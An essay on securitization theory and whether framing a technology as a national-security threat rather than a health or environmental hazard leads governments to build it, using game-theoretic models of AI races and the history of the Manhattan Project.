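# Does Calling a Technology a National-Security Threat Get It Built? Security Framing, Health and Environmental Framing, and AI Risk

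## What does it mean to treat a risk as a security matter?

People who warn about a technology can describe the same danger in two ways. They can present an AI system as a weapon that a rival state may perfect first, or as a product that may injure its users. The question is whether describing a technology as a rival's weapon leads defence establishments to build it, while describing it as a harmful product leads governments to limit it.

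A national-security framing presents a technology mainly as a matter of the nation's survival or its advantage against adversaries. A hazard framing presents it mainly as a source of harm to health, consumers or the environment, whoever owns it. Many speakers use both. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, coded twenty-five American texts on AI by government bodies, technical organisations and the press, and found talk of adversaries alongside talk of risk management. The two tended to appear with different topics, though. The code "regulation" coincided 66 times with "risk" and once with "adversary", while "militarization" coincided 27 times with "risk" and 18 times with "adversary". These texts show how people talk about AI, but they cannot show what governments then do.

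International relations scholars use the term securitization for the process in which talk about security leads people to accept an issue as an existential threat that justifies government measures outside normal politics. Securitization theory comes from the Copenhagen School, whose best-known members are Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. The group is named after the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute.

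### How an issue becomes a security matter

In the 1980s one camp of security scholars studied armies, and another wanted to add poverty, migration and the environment to the list of threats. Ole Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), objected that the reformers still assumed, like the scholars they criticised, that security problems exist before anyone calls them that and that more security is always better. He borrowed from the philosophy of language the idea of a speech act, an utterance that does something by being spoken, such as a promise or the naming of a ship. He argued that when a representative of the state calls a development a security matter, the speaker moves it into a special area and claims a special right to use whatever means will block it.

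Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde turned this into a full framework in their book *Security* (1998). A speaker, or "securitizing actor", claims that something, the "referent object", faces an existential threat and needs extraordinary measures to protect it. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the speakers were George W. Bush and Tony Blair, and the threat was the weapons of mass destruction that Saddam Hussein supposedly held ready for use. The referent object is usually a state or a people, but it can also be an economy, a religious community or a species. The measures may include war, secrecy or the suspension of rights. Until an audience accepts the claim, the speaker has only made a "securitizing move".

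Iraq's weapons of mass destruction did not exist, but securitization theory still applies, because it concerns what people accept as a threat, whether or not they are right. It is less clear whose acceptance counts. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the field by Thierry Balzacq and co-authors, describes Paul Roe's study of the British decision to invade. Blair failed to win the public's moral support but obtained Parliament's formal consent, and the invasion went ahead. One audience can therefore refuse while another, which has the power to authorise the action, consents.

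*Securitization and the Construction of Security* (McDonald, 2008) summarises the school's work as identifying three conditions that make an audience more likely to accept a security claim. The claim has to follow the pattern of a security argument, with a looming disaster and a way to avert it. The speaker's position and the threat's historical resonance also matter. A defence minister has a better chance than a novelist, and an audience that remembers an invasion is easier to persuade that tanks are a threat.

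Researchers agree less about what counts as successful securitization. The 1998 book treats a claim as successful if it gains enough resonance to make emergency measures possible, even if no one takes them. Other researchers look for an actual change of policy. But if an issue counts as securitized only after a government has done something extraordinary, then "securitization leads to extraordinary measures" is true by definition. A fair test of the effects of security talk has to start with the claims, including those that audiences ignored, and see what followed. Balzacq and his co-authors note, however, that the research concentrates on successful cases.

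The framework also leaves open which extraordinary measure a government will choose. Wæver's special right is a right to block a development. A government could use it to forbid a technology it feared, or to build the technology before a rival it feared did.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde place every issue on a scale from non-politicized through politicized to securitized. The state ignores a non-politicized issue, and nobody debates it. Governments make decisions about a politicized issue and spend money on it as part of public policy, and opponents contest what they do. A securitized issue is one that the speaker has taken "beyond the established rules of the game". Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the theory, illustrates the difference with road accidents and terrorism. Traffic kills far more people every year, and societies accept those deaths. Since September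 2001, terrorism has been used to justify mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and successive wars. An issue's position on the scale evidently depends on something other than the number of deaths.

### Why Wæver wanted less security

Desecuritization moves an issue back along the scale, out of emergency treatment and into ordinary political bargaining. The 1998 book calls this the preferred "long-range option". The first of Wæver's several reasons for preferring it is that if rulers decide what counts as a security problem, they can use the label to take control of an issue. Anyone who presses them for change then faces an opponent who may change the rules partway through.

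Wæver's main case was Cold War Europe. The communist governments of the East regarded almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a danger to the regime, and could use that danger to justify repression. Willy Brandt's West German government responded with a policy of reassurance. The reasoning was that a regime with fewer threats to point to would have fewer excuses for repression, and change might then come through trade, culture and argument. Wæver's slogan for this approach was "less security, more politics". He grants that it did not itself bring about the revolutions of 1989, but thinks it helped create the conditions for them.

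Wæver also drew on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, to explain how people reason once they face a security problem. For Clausewitz, war is a contest between two wills that ends in victory or defeat, so each side has reason to commit everything it has. Wæver thought the same structure applies to economic and political contests without military force. He concluded that security and insecurity both involve a threat and differ only in whether somebody has found a response to it, so they are not opposites. Neither word applies to people who face no threat. Maximising security therefore means living with threats while being well guarded against them.

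By the mid-1990s politicians and activists had begun to speak of "environmental security", and Wæver argued against the idea, drawing on other writers. Security has always concerned one will trying to override another, but polluters rarely intend the damage they do. Richard Moss warned that the label invites a centralised, perhaps military, response from the state, which suits environmental problems badly. Daniel Deudney warned that it encourages thinking in terms of "us" and "them", and Wæver adds that a public watching for threats from abroad is likely to overlook its own contribution to the damage. He preferred Buzan's suggestion that environmental problems belong on the economic agenda, where producers, consumers and tax officials would have to count the cost of pollution.

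Wæver infers all of this from the history of a concept, and he describes it as a risk. He also fairly reports a good argument on the other side, that the security label mobilises people. Buzan expected the label to survive in environmental debates because it signals danger and sets priorities. Some later critics, including Michael Albert, go further and argue that the climate crisis is grave enough to deserve securitization, since ordinary politics has not raised the resources it needs.

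Lene Hansen's *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011) identifies a problem with the security label that applies directly to weapons programmes and secret laboratories. Permission to act outside normal rules includes permission to withhold information, so a public that has accepted the emergency may never see the facts that would have led it to withdraw its consent. Hansen also shows that an issue can stop being a security matter in several ways. The parties may resolve the underlying danger, or they may only stop speaking of it in security terms while the larger conflict continues. A new threat may replace the old one. Desecuritization may also silence people who are still in danger, and they can lose funding along with the security label. Hansen takes an example from Megan MacKenzie's work on Sierra Leone, where male former fighters received money and attention after the civil war that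 female former fighters did not.

### Threats larger than a state

In 1995 Wæver argued that security refers to the state, and that "global security" was an unclear phrase with no established practice behind it. He and Buzan loosened this position in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (2009). They still held that most securitization happens at a middle level, where states and similar groups readily cast one another as threats, and that a speaker who appeals on behalf of the whole world has trouble finding an audience. But they now also described macrosecuritizations, in which the referent object is larger than a state, up to humanity as a whole. A macrosecuritization gathers many smaller securitizations under one dominant danger. The usual example is the Cold War, which each side presented as a fight for a whole way of life, and people understood dozens of local conflicts as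 part of it.

The idea matters for technologies whose dangers cross borders, and Nathan Sears has since studied what happens when speakers name humanity as the thing under threat. But a government may accept that a danger is global and still respond only for itself, so claims about a threat to humanity can coexist with conflicting claims about a threat to the nation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells find this tension in American writing on AI, where technical organisations tend to describe a threat to humanity and government documents a threat to the nation. Buzan and Wæver also concede that it is very hard to identify an audience for a claim on this scale.

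### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

Climate change fitted the Copenhagen School's original theory badly because it is slow and uncertain and has no enemy behind it. Several writers had concluded that risk was simply the new form of security, with exceptional measures made permanent and aimed at dangers that were only potential. Olaf Corry took up this problem in *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012) and described a separate logic. A speaker who securitizes calls for defending something valuable against a threat, while one who "riskifies", in Corry's word, calls for controlling the conditions that make harm possible. This second approach, more plainly called risk logic, relies on precaution and regulation and needs no enemy.

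*Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues, 2024) compares both logics with normal politics. The comparison below follows Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's adaptation of it for AI.

| | Threat logic | Risk logic | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker says | Something will directly harm, and may destroy, a thing we value | Certain conditions could lead to harm to a thing we are able to govern | We can measure the thing, adjust it and change it |
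| What follows as a demand | Defend it against an outside danger | Govern it better and make it more resilient | Get the most benefit by trading it off against other goods |
| What the audience permits | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy and unconstrained action, in the name of survival | Precaution, including safety margins | Compromise |

Threat logic and risk logic also differ in staffing and funding. *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens* (Heleen Mees and Jana Surian, 2023) uses a list of signs for each. The signs of threat logic are military and police officials, surveillance tools, civil-defence budgets and grants from defence departments. The signs of risk logic are risk scientists, insurers, probability models and existing policies with a "risk twist".

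Hazard framing mostly leads to responses in the risk and normal-politics columns. When a food regulator sets the limit for a pesticide residue far below the dose that harmed laboratory animals, it is applying a safety margin, which is risk logic. A fuel tax belongs to normal politics, because it lets people go on driving at a price. But a hazard framing describes the kind of harm, and the columns describe how a society handles it, so the match is only a tendency, as Dutch climate policy shows. Mees and Surian read nineteen national policy documents and interviewed seven officials and experts. They found risk logic in the policies on water but little sign of it for heat stress or drought, though a warming climate worsens all of these problems. The Dutch had already long treated flooding as a matter of national security, and the result is a special law, a commissioner and a fund of about €1.25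 billion a year until 2032 for protection against rivers and the sea. Here a security claim with no adversary produced public works and a good deal of planning.

Governments can treat health issues as security threats too. In March 2020 Emmanuel Macron told the French that the country was at war with the new coronavirus, and from the next day his government confined people to their homes. Other governments issued similar orders under emergency powers. These cases had every part of the 1998 scheme, including a head of state who declared the threat and a public that, for a time, accepted the suspension of ordinary freedoms. They also show that extraordinary measures can be limits, since these governments restricted people's movement to reduce exposure to a disease.

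Scholars disagree over whether risk logic is a kind of securitization. Corry treats it as a separate process, while Rhinard and colleagues, following Thomas Diez and others, put it on a continuum as a milder form. Morsut and Rhinard (2025), in *The collective securitisation of climate change*, use the continuum to read 388 United Nations and European Union documents from 1972 to 2023. They find that the UN approached adaptation to climate change through risk, that the EU adopted this approach, and that the EU occasionally brought threat language back into the UN. The continuum captures such exchanges well. It also gives Morsut and Rhinard separate signs for threat and for risk, and so clearer criteria than earlier studies of international organisations, which defined securitization so loosely that any new practice risked counting as securitization. But Corry's separation is more useful for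 asking who builds a technology and who limits it, because a term that covers both an atomic weapons programme and a pesticide limit cannot help explain why a society gets one and not the other.

### Does the word do the work?

Two criticisms of the Copenhagen School matter for any attempt to trace a policy back to a label. Balzacq takes an external view of context, in which the situation exists independently of the security claim and shapes what the claim can achieve, whereas on an internal view the claim itself changes the situation. For him, the immediate setting, such as a summit or committee hearing, and the surrounding institutions, culture and history together determine who is in a position to speak about security and whether anyone will find the claim plausible. Even Wæver allows that an argument that is powerful in one period can sound absurd in another. McDonald goes further, arguing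 that the school mentions the audience and the facilitating conditions but develops them so little that they end up outside the theory, which therefore cannot explain why some claims of threat resonate and others do not.

Juha Vuori defends the original approach, arguing that analysts can take context seriously and still treat security as a speech act, and that doing so keeps responsibility with the people who choose to speak. This defence works for assigning blame, but Balzacq's objection still holds for predicting what a government will do, because the same words from the same minister can lead to a crash programme in a year of war and to no action in a quiet year.

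The second criticism comes from the French political sociologist Didier Bigo and the researchers whom others call the Paris School. They focus less on speeches than on the police officers, border guards, intelligence staff and associated experts who deal with danger professionally. These professionals form what the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu called a field, a social space whose members share interests and habits of work but compete with unequal resources, such as an agency's budget and its standing with other agencies. They claim to know more about the danger than outsiders do, and the field tends to take on related problems. For example, Bigo describes how European security agencies came to handle migration, asylum, drug trafficking and terrorism as one connected problem, which left less room for approaches that began from inequality. Much of this happens without any dramatic declaration.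 Tugba Basaran has shown that governments used ordinary laws to create the airport waiting zones where they hold people under exceptional conditions.

Hansen's reply is that speech still has a role when officials follow security routines that nobody now justifies aloud. Audiences may have approved those routines so often in the past that approval became a habit. If audiences never approved a practice, somebody can still expose it and force politicians to defend it or drop it.

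Bigo's view nonetheless raises the possibility that an agency that already has laboratories, staff and a budget talks about national security to ask for more money. Security talk and construction would then appear together in the record even though the talk had not caused anything to be built. Checking whether the money and engineers were in place before the talk began can help somewhat in judging whether the talk led to the construction.

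## Why would the label change whether a technology gets built?

Even when a minister's warning comes before the money and the engineers, the label affects whether a technology gets built only if it changes what officials decide. Hearing "the enemy will have this" instead of "this will make people ill" could plausibly change seven decisions: who is in danger, what the danger comes from, which agency takes charge, how it measures success, how much it keeps secret, how much it spends, and which laws it may set aside.

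The sequence can stop at any of these points, so the claim cannot be that security talk always leads to construction. *Re-interpreting the Copenhagen School of Security Studies*, a note from the Danish Institute for International Studies, reports a more modest reading by Stefano Guzzini, who treats securitization as a "causal mechanism". Such a mechanism can explain how one government came to build a weapon even if the same talk did not lead to one in another country.

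### From the warning to the budget

In a national-security framing, the danger is a rival that has the technology while the nation lacks it, so acquiring the technology counts as protection. A hazard framing treats the technology itself as a danger to the workers, neighbours and customers it reaches, which means that every new copy adds to the danger, including those their own government owns.

People tend to see an adversary only where they see an intention to harm, and Wæver noted that polluters rarely intend harm. In *Against Aschenbrenner*, a forum post about AI policy, Deogin (2024) imagines a coal plant near a border whose air pollution kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Nobody would expect that country to bomb the plant, but if a missile killed five of its people, it might bomb the launch site. Deudney pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1991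 that the people who cause environmental damage often live in the same country as those who suffer from it.

Deudney also thought that the two kinds of danger call for opposite kinds of organisation. Military bodies are secretive, hierarchical and centralised, and typically use expensive, specialised technology. Environmental protection involves almost everybody, because builders, farmers and factory designers all have to change how they work. An agency is likely to use the tools it already has on a new problem. A defence ministry has weapons laboratories and contractors, while a health regulator has inspectors and permits and usually could not build the technology.

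The agencies also measure success differently. Regulators look at how many people fall ill at a given dose, which does not depend on what any other country is doing, while defence planners look at whether the rival is ahead. By the planners' measure, a technology can succeed even if it injures the people who make it, and no quantity is ever enough because the rival may add more.

Judging a technology by the advantage it gives over rivals can justify building it even when the builder thinks it may kill everyone. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) imagine a United States on the verge of superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. It sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of the system, which would threaten human survival. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back, and it rates a Chinese system as equally disastrous whether China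 controls it or not. A government that cares above all about the state's survival will build, even though it understands the danger to humanity, because it thinks a Chinese system is the likelier danger to the state.

Hansen argued that secrecy can keep the public from learning facts that would change its mind. For a dangerous technology, these include the test results and injury records that a regulator needs. Secrecy also leaves rival countries with less information, and they may assume the worst about the hidden work.

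The label can also change a technology's funding and the laws that apply to it. A defence budget funds development, while a hazard budget funds monitoring and cleanup, or the regulator makes the producer pay for them. Security talk also brings urgency, and Deudney thought that crash programmes are often bad, citing the synthetic-fuel scheme that followed the energy crisis of the 1970s. A hazard framing brings a technology under rules that a security framing may lift. The American Clean Air Act, for example, allows the president to exempt a plant from its limits on hazardous air pollutants for up to two years if the technology to meet them is unavailable and the exemption is in the interest of national security.

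Some of these changes can happen without anyone building a weapon. Deudney reports that Congress adopted Senator Sam Nunn's proposal to spend $200 million on using military facilities for environmental monitoring and research. The security label helped move money and responsibility towards the armed forces, but the work was still environmental. Alarming language also doesn't reliably start the sequence. *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, an article on climate politics, finds that talk of crisis and apocalypse has rarely led to extraordinary measures and has mostly accompanied piecemeal, technocratic risk management. The article argues that this is because apocalyptic talk about the climate combines the logics of security and risk. The result also fits the idea that the source of a danger matters more than its size, since climate change doesn't present a defence ministry with a rival to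 outbuild.

### What each framing should limit

Governments can respond to a dangerous technology with three kinds of limits. Limits on development or production stop or slow the work. Limits on access, such as export controls, classification and non-proliferation rules, deny the technology to others, though the government imposing them may keep it. Limits on exposure, such as a maximum dose for factory workers, reduce harm to people without banning the technology.

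Arms control includes all three kinds of limit. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) sorts agreements by the stage at which they apply. Non-proliferation regimes limit access by trying to keep countries from getting the underlying technology. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions limit making, since they leave the technology available but forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapons. Treaties that cap how many weapons a state may hold also limit making, but more weakly. Rules against using a weapon in certain ways in wartime limit exposure, since states can still keep the weapons.

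Framing a technology as a national-security threat should produce limits on who can access it. Those limits fit well with building it at home, because a government that wants to stay ahead gains as much from slowing its rival as from speeding up its own laboratories. Framing it as a health or environmental hazard should mostly produce limits on exposure. It should limit production only where no level of exposure is tolerable or where producers have a cheap substitute. The hypothesis that hazard framing "produces limits" is therefore too loose, because some limits help production continue. A strict dose limit, for example, can make a weapons plant safer to work in and easier to keep open.

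Counting every rule as restraint would also credit security framing for export controls that protect a government's own programme. The rules that show whether a technology gets built are limits on making it. Governments sometimes accept such limits for security reasons. Scharre and Lamberth note that the signatories of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty wanted above all to avoid a costly arms race. The hypothesis is that a national-security framing makes such limits harder to reach, though still possible.

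### Two states that can build or refrain

Who bears the harm from a technology can change whether a state builds it, as a small example shows. Two rival states each choose whether to build. If both refrain, each gets 3. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both build, each gets 1. The table shows the payoffs when a harm of 2 is added in two ways.

| Harm that the states count | Both refrain | One builds alone | Both build | Best choice |
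|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 each | Builder 4, other 0 | 1 each | Build, whatever the rival does |
| 2 to each builder, at home | 3 each | Builder 2, other 0 | −1 each | Refrain, whatever the rival does |
| 2 to both states if anyone builds | 3 each | Builder 2, other −2 | −1 each | Do what the rival does |

If we count no harm from the technology, a state does better by building whether its rival refrains (4 against 3) or builds (1 against 0). Both therefore build and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had refrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is roughly the situation under a pure national-security framing.

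Under the hazard framing, building also harms the builder's own country. A builder now gets 2 if its rival refrains and −1 if its rival builds, and refraining gives a better result in both cases. Neither state needs to trust the other, since refraining is worth it on domestic grounds alone. The harm has to be large enough, though. In this example, building would still be the better choice if the harm lowered the builder's payoff by less than 1.

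If the harm falls on both states whenever either one builds, a state does better to refrain if its rival refrains (3 versus 2) and to build if its rival builds (−1 versus −2). This is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, in which each state wants to match the other. With a charge of 2, a state should refrain if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to refrain. With a charge of 10, it should refrain if it thinks there is more than a one-in-ten chance that its rival will. But a state that is certain its rival will build should build too, however large the charge, because it will suffer the harm either way and building at least brings the benefits.

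Katzke and Futerman argue that the race for superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They think the danger is so great that each state would refrain with only fairly modest confidence that the other would too, so imperfect inspections could be enough. But they draw on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's work on why arms control is rare to point out that a state has to reveal enough to prove it is refraining without revealing so much that it endangers itself. The secrecy that comes with a national-security framing makes this harder, so the label can damage trust even when both governments fear the same catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about inspecting superintelligence projects because these would need enormous data centres that outsiders could see, though they concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, might remove that advantage.

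The result also depends on whether a second builder adds to the danger. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) considers two parties deciding whether to start AI systems that design their own successors. Each gains 1 by starting, and each start causes expected damage *r* to both. When *r* is 1/4, both start and both benefit. At 3/4 they face a prisoner's dilemma, and at 3/2 neither has a reason to start. But if a second process adds no danger, an *r* of 3/2 creates a trust dilemma, in which each party is better off holding back only if the other does. Conitzer compares this to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. If your neighbour is already burning candles, you lose nothing more by lighting your own.

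The same change alters the last row of the table. If each builder separately lowered both states' payoffs by 2, a state facing a rival that builds would get −3 by building and −2 by refraining, and refraining would be best whether or not the rival builds. So a warning that a technology threatens everyone is more likely to restrain a government when each additional builder makes the catastrophe more probable.

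*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, uses a fuller model in which two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races and wins loses control of the system 15 percent of the time. If the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and uncertainty about the technology is fairly low, the formulas imply that both race as long as they put the harm from losing control below about 1.6 times the value of winning. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each does best to match the other, and above 8.9 both pause. If the loser still receives 30 percent of the winner's benefit, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A speaker can therefore push a government towards racing by exaggerating what the winner gets, without playing down the danger.

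In this model, though, a state that "pauses" keeps developing the technology, but with perfect safety. Under the same winner-takes-all assumptions, it still wins about 18 percent of the time against an equal rival that races. That is why pausing can become the best reply to a racing rival, though it never does in the last row of the table.

All of these models leave out much. The small example has two states with identical payoffs, which each choose once without seeing the other's move, and any state that tries to build succeeds. It also measures military advantage and workers' illness on one scale and treats each government as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues admit similar simplifications and point out that an American administration also has the next election in mind.

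A framing changes how governments perceive the payoffs but not the actual harm, so a government that sees only rivalry will build the technology and suffer harm it did not consider. A framing may also persuade only one of two rival governments. If that government comes to fear harm at home, it will refrain even if its rival is not persuaded. But if it comes to fear a shared catastrophe while its rival still sees only a contest, it should expect the rival to build and will do best to build as well.

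### Usefulness as the real cause

The label may matter less than these explanations suggest. Defence officials may call a technology a national-security matter because it would make a good weapon, and the government may then build it for the same reason. Military usefulness would then explain both the label and the outcome. Hazard framings would look effective at restraining technologies because people mostly apply them to ones the military doesn't want.

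Much of the history of arms control supports this objection. Scharre and Lamberth draw on two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who each listed the factors that make a weapon easy or hard to regulate. The lists differ, but both put a weapon's effectiveness at or near the top. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than chemical ones and do lasting damage to the environment, yet states have accepted far tighter limits on chemical weapons. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to the decisive advantage nuclear weapons give on the battlefield.

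Bigo's point that agencies may produce security talk instead of responding to it also weakens the case that the label gets technologies built. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the language of American government documents on AI depends on which body issues them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mainly used the vocabulary of risk and regulation, while a later State Department statement mentioned neither immediate threats nor future risks.

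Chemical weapons are still a problem for the simple form of the objection, because they are useful. The mere threat of gas forces enemy soldiers into masks that restrict their sight and breathing and spoil their aim. Scharre and Lamberth argue that far more states would use gas if usefulness were all that mattered. They attribute the restraint to the suffering gas causes and to the fear that an enemy would reply in kind. They add that the way states come to regard some weapons as inhumane is "not always logical" and depends on older prohibitions, in this case ancient ones against poison. But fear of a reply in kind is itself a military calculation, so chemical weapons only partly answer the objection.

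The objection is weaker for new technologies, because nobody yet knows how useful they are. The delegates at The Hague in 1899 tried to regulate weapons dropped from balloons and failed to foresee how futile defence against air attack would be. When a technology's value is uncertain, some states hesitate to give it up in case it proves decisive. A speaker who warns of a rival can then raise a government's estimate of the technology's usefulness, so the perceived usefulness that seemed to explain the label is partly a result of it. New technologies also have fewer officials whose careers depend on them, so if a label ever makes a difference, it should do so early.

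Other features of a technology may matter as much as its usefulness. Katzke and Futerman cite work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control is most likely to succeed when outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and when the technology is not integrated into the economy and the armed forces. General-purpose AI fits both conditions poorly, so a government might fail to limit it under any label.

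### Who is under threat

Another explanation accepts that framing matters but holds that its effect depends on whom speakers describe as threatened, not on the word "security." Deogin takes this argument from Nathan Sears, who studied ten attempts to treat something as a danger to all humanity, from atomic energy in the 1940s to the loss of biodiversity. Sears found that where the great powers failed to act together, appeals to the nation's survival had prevailed over appeals to humanity's survival. He also found partial successes, including the ozone layer and biological weapons, in which speakers also invoked survival and emergency and governments accepted restraint.

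Deogin argues that the effect also depends on where people think the danger comes from. Treating AI as a security matter will speed up its development if people think the threat is another country with advanced AI, but the same sense of emergency could support a moratorium if they think the threat is the AI itself. These are the first and last rows of the table in the two-state example, and people can switch between them while still using the word "security".

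Sears counts a warning as a failure when states do not respond strongly enough to reduce the danger, so saying that it failed because governments put the nation first may come close to restating that it failed. The technology's military usefulness could also explain the pattern. Governments may put humanity first when this means giving up little military advantage, and banning a refrigerant sacrifices much less than banning the atomic bomb.

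### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations lead to different predictions when governments label the same technology differently. If the label matters, two governments with similar means and similar rivals should treat the technology differently when one calls it a weapon and the other a hazard. If the decision to build depends on usefulness instead, they should make roughly the same choice whatever their ministers call it.

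Some weapons are labeled differently for policing and for war within the same country. Police forces use expanding bullets that many states renounce in war, and governments may use riot-control agents on their own citizens but not on enemy soldiers, because the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids it. Usefulness doesn't easily explain the difference, since a gas that disperses a crowd would also drive soldiers out of a trench. But these rules are stricter for military use, the opposite of what the hypothesis would suggest. They also limit only who is exposed to the weapons, and factories still make both the bullets and the gas.

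A case in which the label changed while the technology stayed the same would be better evidence. Researchers could then check whether a new agency took over, secrecy tightened and development funding rose after the change. They would still have to rule out other causes, such as a rival's successful test or a discovery that made the technology more useful. This is difficult because ministers tend to change their language when something else has changed.

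We would need to compare cases where speakers described an emergency for humanity with cases where they described one for the nation, involving technologies of similar military value, to separate the effect of the word "security" from the effect of who is threatened. If governments built the technology in both, the emergency language itself might be the cause. If they built it only when the nation was said to be threatened, the threatened party would explain more. Warnings about foreign hazards, such as another country's contaminated exports, would also help, because they name an outsider without claiming that the nation's survival is at stake.

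The atomic bomb is a poor test by itself, because the scientists and officials who promoted it both feared a rival and foresaw an extraordinarily powerful weapon.

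## Did the fear of a rival's atomic bomb hand the technology to its builders?

Fear of a German atomic bomb reached Washington in 1939, but until the second half of 1941 most American officials did not believe that anyone could make a usable bomb during the war. Those two years show what fear of a rival achieved without that belief.

### Two years of warnings

In the summer of 1939, three refugee physicists from Hungary, including Leo Szilard, persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Franklin Roosevelt. *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (Einstein, 1939) began with uranium as a source of power. Einstein called bombs conceivable, "though much less certain", and imagined one that would arrive by boat and destroy a port, since it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He mentioned Germany only at the end, reporting that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak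 mines and that physicists in Berlin were repeating American experiments. He asked for an official to keep in touch with the physicists, a supply of ore, and help finding money for university laboratories, partly from private donors, but he did not ask Roosevelt to build a bomb.

The outbreak of war delayed the letter until mid-October. Roosevelt then set up a small Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, and the physicists got a first grant of $6,000. According to *A bomb without Einstein?* (Wellerstein, 2014), the committee had concluded by early 1941 that atomic bombs were possible in theory but that nobody was likely to build one soon.

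The warnings grew stronger in May 1941, when the physicist Arthur Compton led a review for the National Academy of Sciences. In *Report of the Uranium Committee*, he wrote that the country "must not risk giving an enemy nation the advantage" of using fission in war first, and he foresaw a struggle that might last a decade or more. But he did not expect bombs before 1945, and he thought that radioactive material scattered over enemy territory might come sooner. He recommended six months of intensive research as a step towards experiments that would cost about two million dollars in all. This explicit national-security framing led to a somewhat larger research programme.

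A British calculation changed the Americans' minds. In a 1940 memorandum, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 could destroy the centre of a city. They warned that wind-borne radioactive material might kill people miles away, which they thought might make the bomb unsuitable for Britain to use. They nevertheless urged the government to start production quickly, even if it never meant to attack with the weapon, because they believed that no shelter would protect people from a German bomb and that the best response was to threaten retaliation with another.

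The British government set up the MAUD Committee to study whether an atomic bomb could be built. Its members began "with more skepticism than belief", according to their July 1941 report (the Nuclear Museum's *MAUD Committee Report*). By then they thought that a bomb with about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would equal 1,800 tons of TNT, and that a plant costing about £5 million could supply three bombs a month. The material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943. Their evidence about Germany was thin. The Germans had gone to great trouble to get heavy water, but the committee had since found it to be of little immediate use for a weapon. The committee added that the work would not be wasted even if the war ended first, because no nation would want to be "caught without a weapon of such decisive possibilities". That argument would apply to any future rival, not only Germany.

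Briggs did nothing with the report. When the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant came over from Britain, he was "amazed and distressed" to find that Briggs had locked it in his safe without showing it to his committee, according to a recollection reproduced by Ptak (2008), a dealer in old science books. Oliphant went to more energetic people. The new evidence converted, among others, the chemist James Conant, a senior science administrator who had wanted to shelve the uranium work until the war was over. The Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014) quotes him as saying in September 1941 that he now had before him plans for "a definite, highly effective weapon", and that "if such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first". Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research, took the work away from Briggs's committee. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* credits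 the British document with helping the American effort to "turn the corner".

Between May and September 1941, the fear of Germany stayed roughly the same, but the estimate of what a bomb would weigh, cost and do changed. This supports the objection that military usefulness matters more than the national-security label, though Conant's remark shows how the two worked together. The project was worth the money because it could produce a definite weapon, and the possibility of a German bomb made it urgent. The attack on Pearl Harbor in December removed most of the remaining reasons for delay.

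Germany's decision also suggests that talk of an enemy does not get a weapon built if officials think it will come too late. Germany's leaders were fighting for their regime's survival and had Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists in the world. But according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had judged by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they never turned their research into a large industrial programme.

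Once the American government was convinced, most of the changes expected from a national-security framing followed. The army took over in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge of what became the Manhattan Project. The project spent about $2 billion and kept most of its workers from knowing what they were making. Groves also obtained the highest priority rating for scarce materials. According to the army's official history, cited in *“Always” the target?* (Makhijani, 1995), the project in some periods used more of these top ratings than all other programmes combined.

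### After the German danger passed

If fear of a German bomb was keeping the project going, work should have slowed when the fear proved groundless. British scientists learned in the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, according to FAS (1994), the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, but the Americans did not accept what little the British told them. In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found documents there that he later called "irrefutable" evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind in reactor research (quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*).

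Makhijani, an engineer and critic of nuclear weapons, writes that the discovery "made no difference" because the project had gained its own momentum. Part of that momentum was political, since the officials who had asked for the money now needed to show a result. Congress had begun to ask what was using so many resources, and in March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that a failed project would face "relentless investigation and criticism".

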